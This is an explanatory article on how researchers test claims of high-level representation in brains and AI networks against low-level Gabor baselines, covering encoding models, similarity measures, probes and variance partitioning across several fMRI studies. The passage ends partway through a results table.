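# Low-level baselines and claims of high-level representation in AI systems

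## What does it mean to say that a system represents something at a high level?

In neuroscience and machine learning, a representation is an internal state of a system that stands for something else. A pattern of activity in a brain region may stand for a face, and the activation of a unit in an artificial neural network may stand for a place or the sense of a word. Researchers call a representation high-level when it stands for an object category, a meaning or an abstract concept, and low-level when it stands for a simple property of the input, such as an edge, the brightness of a patch or the length of a sentence. The evidence for high-level representation is usually a statistical finding that a description of what the inputs mean predicts the activity, or that the activity resembles that of a brain or another network. But simple properties vary along with meaning and can produce the same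 statistics. Researchers therefore fit a low-level baseline, a second model that contains only simple properties, to the same activity and see how much it explains.

Suppose that a neural network sorts photographs by the kind of scene they show, and that one of its units, a single element that outputs one number per image, is highly active for photographs of beaches. The unit may respond to beaches, or only to long horizontal lines like the one where the sea meets the sky in most beach photographs. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) labelled units using the 60 segmented images that activated each one most strongly. Online workers looked at these images, wrote down their theme and placed it in one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to objects and whole scenes. Early layers had more units for simple elements, and later layers had more for objects and scenes.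 A worker who saw 60 beaches would write "beach", but a unit that responded only to horizontal lines could have many of the same top images. Telling the two apart requires showing the unit a desert horizon or a beach from directly above, or finding a statistical substitute for that experiment.

### Encoding models, similarity scores and probes

A stimulus is one input to the system, such as a photograph or a sentence. The target is the activity that researchers want to explain, such as the activation of one network unit or the response of one voxel, a small cube of brain tissue whose activity functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures through changes in blood oxygen. A feature space is a set of numbers that researchers compute from each stimulus to serve as one hypothesis about what the target responds to. For the beach unit, one feature space might hold a 1 or a 0 for each of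 several hundred categories. Another might hold the amount of horizontal, vertical and diagonal contrast in each part of the picture.

An encoding model is a regression that predicts the target from a feature space. It is usually linear, with the prediction ŷ = Xβ, where X has one row per stimulus and one column per feature, and β holds the weights. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025), a tutorial on the method, fits the weights by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Even with this penalty, a regression with many features can fit the noise in the responses it learns from. The model must therefore be scored on stimuli that were not used in the fitting, which researchers call held-out prediction.

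The usual score is the explained variance, R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², where y is the measured response, ŷ is the model's prediction, and ȳ is the mean response. It is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the mean, and negative for one that does worse. A semantic model is an encoding model whose features describe meaning. Its raw advantage is its R² minus that of the low-level baseline.

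Brain responses to the same picture vary from one showing to the next, but an encoding model makes the same prediction every time, so it can explain only the part of the variance that repeats. The noise ceiling is the share of the variance that repeats, and researchers estimate it by showing the same stimuli several times. An R² of 0.2 is good in a voxel with a ceiling of 0.25 and poor in one with a ceiling of 0.8. A network unit with fixed weights and no random component gives the same activation for the same input, so its ceiling is 1.

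Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how far apart two systems place the same stimuli. For each system, researchers compute a dissimilarity between the activity patterns evoked by every pair of stimuli, commonly one minus the correlation between the two patterns. This gives one matrix per system, and the RSA score is the correlation between the two matrices. The score goes up if beaches lie close together and far from kitchens in both systems, even when the systems have different numbers of units.

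Centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores how similar two networks' activations are on the same inputs. With the activations in matrices X and Y, one row per stimulus and each column centred on zero, the linear version is ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating either set of activations, or multiplying it by a constant, leaves the score unchanged. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested such scores on 35 vision models from several families. RSA and linear CKA separated the families about equally well, as expected, since the two are mathematically equivalent with suitable centring. Linear predictivity, which measures how well an unconstrained linear map from one network's activations predicts the other's, separated them less well. A claim that two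 networks are similar is therefore incomplete unless it names the measure.

A probe does the reverse of an encoding model. It is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property, such as "indoor" or "past tense", from a network's activations. Most probes are linear because researchers reason that one more layer of the network could extract whatever a linear probe can.

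### What a Gabor filter detects

For images, the standard low-level baseline consists of Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades out towards its edges. In symbols it is a wave multiplied by a bell curve:

exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) · cos(2π(x cos θ + y sin θ) / λ + ψ)

Here σ sets the size of the patch, θ the orientation of the stripes, λ their width and ψ their exact placement. Applying the filter means multiplying it with the image pixel by pixel and adding up the results. The sum is large where the image has an edge or stripe of matching orientation and width, and near zero in uniform areas such as blank sky. Spatial frequency is the number of stripes per degree of visual angle, so high frequencies correspond to fine detail and low ones to broad shapes. A Gabor wavelet pyramid is a set of these filters at many positions, orientations and scales.

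Vision scientists use the Gabor filter to model neurons in the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that many neurons there respond to edges of one orientation at one place. A single Gabor filter describes what they called a simple cell. A complex cell, whose response depends less on the edge's exact position, needs two filters with stripes a quarter of a cycle apart. The model squares their outputs and adds them together. Many models then divide the result by the activity of neighbouring neurons. According to *Normalization by orientation-tuned surround in human V1-V3*, models of this kind capture many properties of V1 neurons reasonably well. The more recent *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* still uses these formulas to simulate idealised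 simple and complex cells.

The account is far from complete. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) recorded from 166 suitable neurons in two monkeys. A Gabor filter bank explained 45.6% of the variance that any model could have explained, and features from a network trained to recognise objects explained 51.6%. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) reached 56% on the same monkey data with a network of only two layers. The first layer consisted of Gabor-like filters and filters that compare a spot with its surround.

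Even in V1, the textbook example of a low-level area, features from an object-recognition network outperformed Gabor filters by six points. The best features came from the fifth of the network's sixteen convolutional layers. An advantage of that size over Gabor filters can therefore come from better low-level features, without any representation of object categories.

### Three senses of "high-level"

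Researchers call a representation high-level for three different reasons, and a representation can satisfy one without the others.

One reason to call a representation high-level is that semantic labels predict it. The beach unit qualifies if the label "beach" predicts its activation on new photographs. This is a weak requirement. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, consider a V1 neuron that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. On the most permissive notion of representation, the neuron represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a texture all at once, because its activity correlates with each of them. Asking whether the activity carries information about the category doesn't help either. Processing cannot create information about a stimulus, so any information about beaches in the later layers was already in the pixels.

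A more demanding reason to call a representation high-level is that it tolerates changes in low-level features. A unit that represents beaches in this way responds to a beach even when the horizon is out of frame, and does not respond to a horizon over wheat. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, call this invariance and define it as 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s), where r is the response, s is the feature of interest, n is the other features, H is uncertainty, and I is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Invariance equals 1 when, among stimuli with the same s, the low-level features do not help predict the response.

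The third reason is that the system uses the representation to produce its behaviour. If the network labels a picture "beach" partly because this unit is active, the unit has a causal role. Pohl and colleagues call this functionality and stress that correlations are not enough to establish it.

Comparing encoding models directly tests whether category labels improve the prediction of a response once Gabor features are in the model. Pohl and colleagues explain the logic with an experiment on apples. If all the ripe apples are red and all the unripe ones green, a neural response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Using a variety that can be green when ripe separates the two, because among green apples a pure colour response carries no information about ripeness. They write the relevant quantity as I(s; r | n), the information the response carries about ripeness among apples of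 one colour. The comparison of encoding models applies the same test by regression, using pictures that nobody designed for the purpose.

The comparison can also be reversed to test for tolerance. If Gabor features do not improve the predictions of a model that already has the labels, the unit appears tolerant of whatever those features measure. Both comparisons are limited because a fitted model gives only a lower bound on how strongly a response depends on something. A crude low-level baseline can therefore make the labels appear to contribute more than they do. A finding of tolerance depends on detecting no effect, so a better baseline may overturn it.

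Comparison with a low-level baseline can't show whether a system uses what it represents. Showing that requires intervening on the system's activity. Pohl and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which electrically stimulating motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys biased the direction of motion the animals reported. The equivalent for a network is to remove units. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) removed units from a scene classifier one at a time and measured how much its accuracy on "ski resort" fell. The four units that mattered most detected things one sees at ski resorts.

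Without that step, a match between a unit and a concept can mean little. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes this objection to network dissection, a method that matches the image regions where a unit is active to regions that people have labelled. The method counts a unit as a detector when the overlap exceeds just 4% of the two regions' combined area, and the match alone does not show whether removing the unit would change how the network handles the concept.

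Removal can also mislead, because a network might well recognise beaches by their horizons. Deleting a unit that detects only horizons would then lower the network's accuracy on beaches, so the unit would pass the test of use while failing the test of tolerance.

### Why natural images build the problem in

If there were few links like the one between horizons and beaches, experimenters could deal with them one by one. Henderson, Tarr and Wehbe (2023), in *Low-level tuning biases in higher visual cortex*, measured how general these links are. They took 50,000 photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes with the objects outlined and named. From greyscale versions they computed 96 Gabor channels, covering 12 orientations at 8 spatial frequencies, within windows of many sizes and positions. They labelled each window for whether it contained faces, buildings, animate objects,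 inanimate objects, small objects and large objects, and each whole photograph as indoor or outdoor.

They then computed a partial correlation between each channel and each category by removing from both whatever the other seven categories could predict and correlating what was left. A link between outdoor scenes and horizontal lines therefore cannot come merely from the buildings in outdoor photographs.

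Outdoor scenes were associated with horizontal orientations and high spatial frequencies, so the beach unit's problem applies to outdoor scenes more generally. Large objects, inanimate objects and buildings were also associated with horizontal orientations, though buildings were more strongly associated with vertical ones. Faces, animate objects and small objects were associated with diagonals, with faces and animate objects linked to lower spatial frequencies.

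Henderson and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to detect each category from all 96 channels, using equal numbers of pictures with and without the category. It separated indoor from outdoor scenes better in large windows and towards the edge of the picture, and detected faces and animate objects better in small windows and near the centre. The feature space therefore carries a good deal of information about categories even though it contains none, and it would carry more if it included colour.

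The same entanglement appeared in the brain. Henderson and colleagues used fMRI recordings from eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 COCO photographs, none of them among the 50,000. For each voxel, they fitted a Gabor model and a semantic model with 200 category features. They then fitted each model to what the other left unexplained, to measure the variance it alone accounts for. The semantic model explained less in this second fit, and the proportional drop was largest in early visual areas. The Gabor model also explained much less. Its unique contribution was modest, particularly in higher areas, but in every region it still predicted many voxels better than a null baseline, the score it reached after the researchers shuffled the pictures.

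Each region's preferred orientations also stayed largely the same after category responses were removed. Face-selective areas, for instance, responded most to the tilted orientations associated with faces in photographs. So category labels predict responses in the areas that neuroscientists treat as models of high-level vision, but low-level changes still affect those responses.

Henderson and colleagues favour the view that this low-level tuning helps the brain to work out the category, in which case a preference for tilted edges is part of how a region detects faces. On a rival view, which they trace to earlier work by Mahon and Caramazza, such regions code categories as such, and the tuning is left over from earlier stages of processing. The match between each region's tuning and its category supports the first view, but no one intervened on the activity, so the data cannot show that the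 tuning contributes to categorisation. The Gabor features may also have stood in for aspects of a scene that 200 yes-or-no labels leave out. In an AI system, evidence that a unit responds to horizontal edges does not refute the claim that it helps to detect beaches, but it makes the success of the label "beach" weak evidence that the unit responds to anything more than the edges.

### Four kinds of claim about AI systems

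Claims that an AI system has high-level representations come in four main forms, and each has a low-level explanation to rule out.

- *Semantic features predict its activations.* The beach unit is a case of this, and so is a language model whose activations one can predict from the senses of the words it reads. The rival explanation is that edges, or sentence length, predict them just as well.
- *It matches high-level brain areas.* Here researchers predict brain responses from a network's activations, or compare the two by RSA. In Henderson and colleagues' data, features from AlexNet, an image-classification network, predicted the higher visual areas better than Gabor features did. But Cadena and colleagues found that object-recognition features also do best in V1, so a good match does not reveal at what level the shared content lies.
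- *It converges with other models.* A high RSA or CKA score between two networks is the usual evidence. Two networks that both sorted pictures mainly by spatial frequency would space them alike too, and would score highly without any shared concept.
- *A probe reads out a concept.* Baker and colleagues count this as evidence that the information is present in a usable format, and deny that it can show use. Their example is a network that learned only to categorise objects: a linear probe can recover the objects' pose from its middle layers, although pose is no part of its task. A probe may also succeed on the strength of the input alone, as Henderson and colleagues' classifier did when it read categories from 96 Gabor channels.

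## How do researchers test a semantic model against a Gabor model?

Researchers fit two encoding models to the same responses, one with Gabor features and one with semantic features, and compare how well they predict responses to new pictures. They then fit a third model with both sets of features to see how much of the variation in responses the first two both explain. Visual neuroscientists developed this procedure using fMRI recordings, and it applies to artificial networks with little change.

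### The Gabor wavelet pyramid, step by step

Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, turned a photograph into a predicted voxel response in five steps.

1. Filter the picture. They converted the photograph to greyscale, subtracted the average brightness, and shrank the part of it that drives the voxel to 64 × 64 pixels. (A coarser fit had already located that part.) They then applied Gabor filters at five spatial frequencies: 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 cycles across the region. At frequency f the filters sit on an f × f grid, so one large filter covers the region at the coarsest scale and 256 small ones tile it at the finest. With eight orientations at every grid position, there are (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256) × 8 = 2,728 combinations of place, size and orientation.
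2. Combine each quadrature pair. Every combination has two filters a quarter of a cycle apart, as in the model of a complex cell. If the picture contains matching stripes of contrast A, the two outputs are proportional to A cos φ and A sin φ, where φ depends on exactly where the stripes fall. The squares of the two add up to A² whatever φ is, and this sum is the energy.
3. Compress the energy. Doubling the contrast of a picture quadruples its energy. Kay and colleagues took the square root, which brings the feature back into proportion with A.
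4. Fit the weights. Each voxel has its own weight for each of the 2,728 features, plus one for overall brightness and a constant, which makes 2,730 numbers. There were only 1,750 photographs to fit them on, so ordinary least squares could have matched the training responses perfectly, noise included. Kay and colleagues instead started every weight at zero, adjusted the weights in small steps, and stopped when the error on a reserved fifth of the responses no longer fell.
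5. Predict new pictures. The weighted sum of a new photograph's features is the predicted response.

When Kay and colleagues ran the regression on the raw filter outputs, without squaring them, the fits were very poor. In *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*, Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011) describe the general design as a linearising feature space, in which a fixed nonlinear transformation turns pixels into features and only the linear weights differ from voxel to voxel. Category labels fit the same design. The step from pixels to the label "beach" is far more nonlinear than anything in the pyramid, but a human labeller does it beforehand. The regression that follows is the same kind, so comparing the two models means comparing their features.

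### What Gabor features can do without any semantics

The two subjects, both co-authors of the study, each viewed the 1,750 training photographs and a separate set of 120 test photographs in the scanner. The recordings covered V1 and the neighbouring areas V2 and V3. Kay and colleagues used the 500 voxels with the best models to predict the pattern of activity that each test photograph should evoke. For each measured pattern, they then picked the photograph whose predicted pattern correlated with it most strongly. With responses averaged over 13 showings, they picked correctly for 110 photographs (92%) in one subject and 86 (72%) in the other, compared with 0.8% expected by chance. With a single showing, the rates were 51% and 32%.

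None of the 2,730 numbers represents what a photograph depicts. The method can pick out a photograph of a dog from 119 others without any feature for dogs, so its success rate alone doesn't show that these areas hold a rich description of the scene. When the method failed, it tended to choose a photograph that looked similar to the right one.

Kay and colleagues also tested their model against a simpler one. The early visual areas are retinotopic, meaning that neighbouring points in the picture drive neighbouring patches of cortex, so perhaps identification required only information about where each photograph had contrast. Their retinotopy-only model kept the location and size of the region that drives each voxel, but used just two features, brightness and contrast within that region. Averaged over the two participants, it identified 55% of the 120 photographs, against 82% for the full pyramid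 model. The gap widens with more candidate photographs. By extrapolation, accuracy would fall to 10% at about 130,000 candidates for the retinotopy-only model and about three billion for the full pyramid model.

Orientation and spatial frequency therefore add a lot, and further tests suggested that spatial frequency adds more than orientation does. But a model with two features per voxel still got more than half the photographs right. If Kay and colleagues had compared the pyramid only with chance, they could have credited all of its success to orientation and spatial frequency.

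The pyramid also predicted responses less well in areas further from V1. Among the first participant's voxels with a strong signal, a simplified version made significant predictions for 94% in V1, 85% in V2 and 61% in V3. The full model predicted responses poorly in V4, the next area along.

### A semantic model on the same recordings

*Bayesian Reconstruction of Natural Images from Human Brain Activity* (2009) compared a semantic model with the Gabor model, which it calls the structural model, on these same recordings. The semantic model used a label for the category of scene in each photograph. In their review, Naselaris and colleagues write that the two models predicted activity equally well but in different voxels, the structural model in early visual areas and the semantic model at higher stages, further forward in the brain. The 2009 paper reports that semantic category alone could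 explain much of the variance in those anterior areas.

The study then ran both models in reverse to reconstruct what a person had seen. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a picture given the brain activity is proportional to the probability of the activity given the picture times the prior probability of the picture. The encoding models supply the first term, and statistics about natural images supply the second. The reconstructions matched the originals in spatial layout and semantic category, but the prior had a substantial effect on their quality, so a convincing reconstruction partly reflects what photographs generally look like.

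The crossover between early and anterior areas is stronger evidence than a semantic advantage in one area would be. If category labels predicted better only because they made the regression more flexible or because the scoring favoured them, they should have predicted better in V1 as well. The crossover is weaker evidence that anterior areas respond to meaning. Kay and colleagues' Gabor pyramid already failed in V4, so a semantic model could outperform it in areas beyond V4 without predicting well. A head-to-head comparison also doesn't show whether low-level features could explain the same variance as the category labels. Researchers need a model with both sets of features to test that.

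### Dividing up the explained variance

Variance partitioning compares three scores on held-out pictures. Write R²(G) for the explained variance of the Gabor model, R²(S) for that of the semantic model, and R²(G,S) for that of the joint model, whose feature matrix places the columns of the two side by side. Whatever the joint model explains beyond the Gabor model must come from the semantic features, and the reverse holds too:

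- unique to semantic = R²(G,S) − R²(G)
- unique to Gabor = R²(G,S) − R²(S)
- shared = R²(G) + R²(S) − R²(G,S)

The last line follows because adding the two separate scores counts the overlap twice, while the joint score counts it once.

If Gabor features explain 0.20 of the variance in the beach unit's activation, category labels explain 0.26, and both together explain 0.30, then the labels explain 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 that the Gabor features do not, and the Gabor features explain 0.30 − 0.26 = 0.04 that the labels do not. The shared part is 0.20 + 0.26 − 0.30 = 0.16, which is more than half of what the joint model explains and could be due to either set of features.

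The raw advantage of the semantic model is 0.26 − 0.20 = 0.06, which is also 0.10 − 0.04. The match is no accident. Subtracting the unique Gabor part from the unique semantic part cancels the joint score:

[R²(G,S) − R²(G)] − [R²(G,S) − R²(S)] = R²(S) − R²(G)

The raw advantage equals the difference between the two unique parts because the shared part cancels out. Units with the same two separate scores therefore have the same raw advantage, but their unique and shared parts can differ greatly depending on the joint score.

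| Joint model | Unique to semantic | Unique to Gabor | Shared | Raw advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

In the top row, the unit responds independently to categories and to edges. In the bottom row, the labels explain everything the Gabor features explain.

A semantic model can also score lower than a Gabor model and still explain something the Gabor model misses, which a researcher would overlook by reporting only the better model. If the separate scores were swapped, so that the Gabor model explained 0.26 and the semantic model 0.20, and the joint model still explained 0.30, the semantic model would score 0.06 lower but add 0.04 that the Gabor features miss.

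Two overlapping circles can't always represent the explained variance, because the shared part can be negative. Suppose a semantic feature is the sum of two independent quantities, A and B, with equal variance. The unit's response is proportional to A, and a Gabor feature measures B. Alone, the semantic feature explains half the variance in the response and the Gabor feature explains none. Together they explain all of it, because the regression can subtract B from the semantic feature. The shared part is then 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, and the Gabor feature's unique share is 0.5, even though the unit doesn't respond to B. A feature with unique variance improves the prediction when added to the other features, but the system may not respond to what that feature measures.

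With three models A, B and C, the explained variance divides into seven parts. To estimate them, researchers need seven regressions: one for each model alone, one for each pair and one for all three.

- unique to A = R²(A,B,C) − R²(B,C)
- shared by A and B only = R²(A,C) + R²(B,C) − R²(C) − R²(A,B,C)
- shared by all three = R²(A) + R²(B) + R²(C) − R²(A,B) − R²(A,C) − R²(B,C) + R²(A,B,C)

Adding a third model usually reduces the unique part of each of the other two. In the beach example, adding a model of how far away things are would split the 0.10 into a part that only the labels explain and a part that labels and distance both explain. A third model also makes the estimates less precise, because each score has some measurement error and the part that all three models share is calculated from seven scores.

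### Three explanations of the scene areas

Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, applied this three-way partition to an unresolved dispute about three regions of the human brain. The parahippocampal place area (PPA), the retrosplenial complex (RSC) and the occipital place area (OPA) all respond more to places than to objects. Some researchers held that these regions respond to simple image properties, others to the spatial layout of a scene, and others to the categories of things in it.

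The recordings came from earlier work in the same laboratory. In *Natural Scene Statistics Account for the Representation of Scene Categories*, Stansbury, Naselaris and Gallant (2013) had used an algorithm to learn 20 scene categories based on which objects tend to occur together in photographs. Those categories predicted activity in anterior visual areas, including all three scene regions, but not in V1 to V4. As a control, Stansbury and colleagues trained the algorithm on artificial scenes made by shuffling objects between photographs, and the resulting categories predicted activity less accurately. This control is a good test of whether the natural grouping of objects matters, but it can't rule out that edges or distance explain the result, because a semantic model with shuffled labels includes neither.

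Lescroart and colleagues used data from four people who had each looked at 1,386 photographs of natural scenes. They fitted models based on three feature spaces to the data for 1,260 photographs, which each person saw twice, and tested them on the other 126, which each person saw twelve times.

- *Fourier power* has nine features. A Fourier transform breaks a picture down into waves of every orientation and spatial frequency. Lescroart and colleagues averaged the strength of these waves in four orientations and two frequency bands, and added the total as a ninth number. Unlike a Gabor pyramid, these features do not register where in the picture an edge lies.
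- *Subjective distance* has five features, one for each range from under about two feet to over a hundred. Three people judged how far away the main content of each photograph was after seeing it for 300 milliseconds, and the median counted. Their ratings correlated at about 0.85.
- *Object categories* have 19 yes-or-no features, one for each label such as "sky", "furniture", "edifice" or "few humans".

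Lescroart and colleagues fitted each model by ordinary least squares. They scored it by squaring the correlation between predicted and measured responses and dividing by the noise ceiling. They used V1 and the fusiform face area (FFA) as checks, because researchers have good reason to expect the Fourier power model to predict responses best in V1 and the category model to predict them best in the FFA. The results matched both expectations.

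Fitting only the semantic model could have misled researchers into concluding that V1, the first visual area of the cortex, represents food. In the category model, V1 voxels had positive weights for fruit and vegetables, prepared food and "creepy animals". Lescroart and colleagues write that "it seems unlikely that V1 truly represents fruits and vegetables", and suspect that photographs of these categories differ in Fourier power.

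The category model made the best predictions in PPA and OPA. In RSC it beat the Fourier power model, but its lead over the subjective distance model was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). But all three models predicted all three regions quite accurately, and the ranking varied from person to person.

Variance partitioning showed that, in each scene region, most of the variance explained by any one model was also explained by the other two. Only the category model explained any unique variance there. In V1, only the Fourier power model did, and in FFA, only the category model.

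Lescroart and colleagues traced the overlap to correlations between features in the photographs. Fine horizontal detail correlated with the labels "sky" and "water" (0.27 for each), and "sky" correlated with distant scenes (0.39). Fine horizontal detail also correlated with distance in the pictures from two earlier studies, both of which had argued that the scene regions represent spatial layout.

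Features from different spaces had an average correlation of only 0.11, yet the models overlapped heavily in the variance they explained. To find out why, Lescroart and colleagues simulated responses for 761 voxels, the number they had recorded in the scene regions. Each model explained unique variance when the simulated voxels had partly random weights, but most of the variance was shared when they had the weights fitted to the real voxels. The scene regions respond most strongly to features that occur together in photographs: buildings, sky, distance and fine horizontal detail. A low average correlation between two feature spaces therefore doesn't rule out a large overlap, because the overlap depends on the correlation between the features that drive the response.

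### Why Lescroart and colleagues favoured no hypothesis

Lescroart and colleagues concluded that there was no good basis for favouring any of the three hypotheses, although one could argue for the category hypothesis from these numbers. The category model made the best predictions in two of the three regions, and in all three it was the only model that explained unique variance. Several considerations still support their conclusion.

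Most of the explained variance was shared, and regression cannot determine which features account for it. Fourier power and distance use fewer features and are presumably easier to compute than abstract labels, but that simplicity doesn't settle the question either, because neither predicted better than the categories or explained any variance that the categories did not.

Nasr and Tootell had also found evidence that Fourier power itself affects PPA, which responded more to horizontal and vertical lines than to diagonal ones, even in pictures of simple shapes with no scene. Fourier power should therefore have explained some unique variance in PPA, but it explained none. Lescroart and colleagues offer two explanations. Nasr and Tootell's result may not extend to natural photographs. Alternatively, Fourier power may have a real effect but no unique variance, because it was so closely tied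 to category in the photographs that the partition counted its effect as shared.

Each feature space was also only one version of a broader idea. Lescroart and colleagues list Gabor wavelets among the low-level alternatives they did not try. Their nine Fourier features leave out position, so some of the variance that only the categories explain could come from where edges lie in a photograph.

They recommend natural photographs chosen so that the rival features vary as widely as usual but are less correlated. They argue that filtering out the troublesome frequencies would not be enough, because nonlinear processing in the visual system can reintroduce them, and models fitted to artificial stimuli tend to predict responses to natural ones poorly.

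### Choosing less entangled pictures

Groen and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*, chose their pictures to keep the correlations between three models low. The models described what people can do in a scene (functions), which objects it contains, and how a late layer of AlexNet, an image-classification network, responds to it. The researchers drew 10,000 random sets of 30 scene categories and noted the lowest correlation between the models' dissimilarity matrices. They then kept drawing until they found a set with a lower correlation. In that set, the matrices correlated at 0.23 to 0.26.

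Twenty people viewed the scenes in a scanner and later arranged them on a screen by similarity. As in RSA, the data to be predicted were a dissimilarity matrix, with 435 distances between pairs of the 30 categories. The partition worked as before, using seven regressions to predict these distances from the models' distances.

For the arrangements on the screen, functions uniquely accounted for 37.6% of the variance that the three models explained together, network features for 29.0% and objects for 1.4%. All three models shared 8.4%, compared with 27.4% in an earlier study with 311 categories, so the selection had reduced the overlap. In the brain, by contrast, network features uniquely accounted for 71.1% of the explained variance in PPA and 68.9% in OPA, while objects and functions each accounted for about 5% or less. The results for RSC, which the study calls the medial place area, were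 too unreliable to interpret.

Object labels were thus nearly redundant in the regions where Lescroart and colleagues had found unique variance for object categories. The two studies differ in their pictures, labels and targets, so the contrast is only suggestive. But Groen and colleagues also used a much stronger visual model, a network layer instead of nine Fourier features. The success of a late layer doesn't show that these regions respond to meaning, either. In PPA, the third of the network's eight layers did about as well as the last two, and Groen and colleagues suggest that visual features of intermediate complexity may drive the responses. They included no Gabor model, so their partition cannot show how much simpler features would have explained.

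A unique share also depends on the set of pictures, not only on the system being tested. When Groen and colleagues reanalysed the earlier study's behavioural data using only their own 30 categories, the unique share of the network features rose from 7.1% to 28.0%, although only the choice of scenes had changed.

### Penalties and unequal numbers of features

Lescroart and colleagues avoided regularisation (the use of penalties or early stopping to keep weights small) because it complicates the partition of variance. They could do without it because they had only 33 features to fit to 1,260 training photographs. Researchers who use a Gabor pyramid with thousands of features have to regularise.

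To illustrate the complication, suppose that a set of 20 category features and a set of 500 Gabor features each truly account for 0.20 of a voxel's variance, spread evenly across the features in each set, and that the remaining 0.60 is noise. All 520 features are uncorrelated across 1,000 training pictures. The true raw advantage and the true shared variance are both zero.

Ridge regression with penalty λ multiplies each least-squares weight by s = n / (n + λ), where n is the number of training pictures. For a space with p features, true variance V and noise variance σ², the expected explained variance on new pictures is

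(2s − s²)V − s²pσ²/n

The first term is the signal that the shrunken weights still capture, and the second is the loss from estimating p weights from noisy data. Without a penalty, s is 1, and the category model scores 0.188 while the Gabor model scores −0.10, which is worse than predicting the mean. With the best penalty for each model, 60 for the categories and 1,500 for the Gabor features, the scores are 0.189 and 0.080. The category model leads by 0.109 only because it has fewer weights to estimate.

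The joint model adds a further distortion if it uses one penalty for both spaces. The best single penalty is about 780, which is too strong for the categories and too weak for the Gabor features, and the joint score is 0.225. The partition attributes 0.145 of this to the categories alone, 0.036 to the Gabor features alone and 0.044 to both, although nothing is shared.

Banded ridge regression gives each feature space its own penalty. It chooses the weights that minimise

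‖y − X_G β_G − X_S β_S‖² + λ_G ‖β_G‖² + λ_S ‖β_S‖²

where G marks the Gabor features and S the semantic ones. Researchers pick the two penalties by cross-validation, which means trying many combinations and scoring each on training pictures left out of the fit. In the invented case the joint score rises to 0.269, and the partition gives 0.189 to the categories, 0.080 to the Gabor features and nothing to both. A very large penalty on one space removes it from the model, so a useless feature space need not drag the joint score below that of the other space alone. The price is computation: ten candidate values per penalty make 100 combinations for two spaces and 1,000 for three.

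Separate penalties cannot isolate the effects of features that occur together in the pictures, or remove the disadvantage of having more weights to estimate. The Gabor features still score 0.080 when their true contribution is 0.20. Using more pictures reduces the semantic model's false lead, from 0.109 to 0.025 with 10,000 pictures and to almost nothing with a million. Researchers can't show a million photographs to a person in a scanner, but they can run that many through a vision network.

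## What must a low-level baseline contain?

A semantic model can outperform a low-level baseline simply because the baseline omits a low-level property that drives the response. Such an omission may explain why two studies of the human scene areas reached opposite results. Lescroart and Gallant (2019), in *Human Scene-Selective Areas Represent 3D Configurations of Surfaces*, found that the distance and direction of the surfaces in a scene predicted responses better than Gabor features did. Shafer-Skelton, Brady and Serences (2026), in *A 2D Gabor-wavelet baseline model out-performs a 3D surface model*, made a similar comparison with other pictures and found that the Gabor features predicted responses better. Surfaces raise the same difficulty as a category label such as "beach", because they are a higher-level property than edges and the edges in a picture vary with them.

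### Surfaces ahead in films, edges ahead in photographs

Lescroart and Gallant showed people films of computer-rendered scenes. Their surface model used 91 features to describe how far away the large surfaces were, which way they faced and where there was sky. The feature values came from the geometry of the scenes, whereas most earlier experiments had sorted scenes into types such as "open" and "closed" (Lescroart, abstract for *The 15th Asia-Pacific Conference on Vision (APCV), 2019*).

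Lescroart and Gallant built three low-level baselines from still frames of the films and used the best one, a Gabor pyramid with 1,425 features. They also lit and textured the scenes so that edges would reveal less about surfaces. A hard shadow, for instance, creates an edge on a floor where no surface ends. The surface model still predicted responses in PPA, OPA and RSC much better than the baseline, and it explained variance that the baseline did not. They concluded that these areas represent surfaces at least partly independently of low-level features.

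Shafer-Skelton and colleagues tested whether this lead would hold for photographs. Eight people viewed 300 greyscale photographs, mostly of rooms, from a collection that includes measured distances for every picture. Each photograph appeared for half a second with two small shapes on top. In some runs the viewers judged which shape lay on the nearer part of the scene, and in others they judged which shape was a square.

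The Gabor baseline had 300 features. One surface model had 27, each giving the share of the picture with a particular combination of distance (one of three) and direction (one of nine). The other measured these shares separately in each quarter of the picture, giving 108 features. The researchers had picked the photographs to tell the two surface models apart, and the selection happened to separate surfaces from edges as well. The dissimilarity matrices of the Gabor model and the 27-feature model correlated at −0.002, compared with 0.274 in Lescroart and Gallant's test films.

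All three models predicted responses above chance in all three regions (p < 0.014), and the Gabor model beat both surface models in each of them (p < 0.0026). Neither surface model explained significant unique variance anywhere (p > 0.12 for the 27-feature model and p > 0.41 for the 108-feature model). The Gabor features did in all but one comparison, as these p-values for their unique variance show:

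| Region | Against the 108-feature surface model | Against the 27-feature surface model |
|---|---|---|
| OPA | 0.0006 | 0.0018 |
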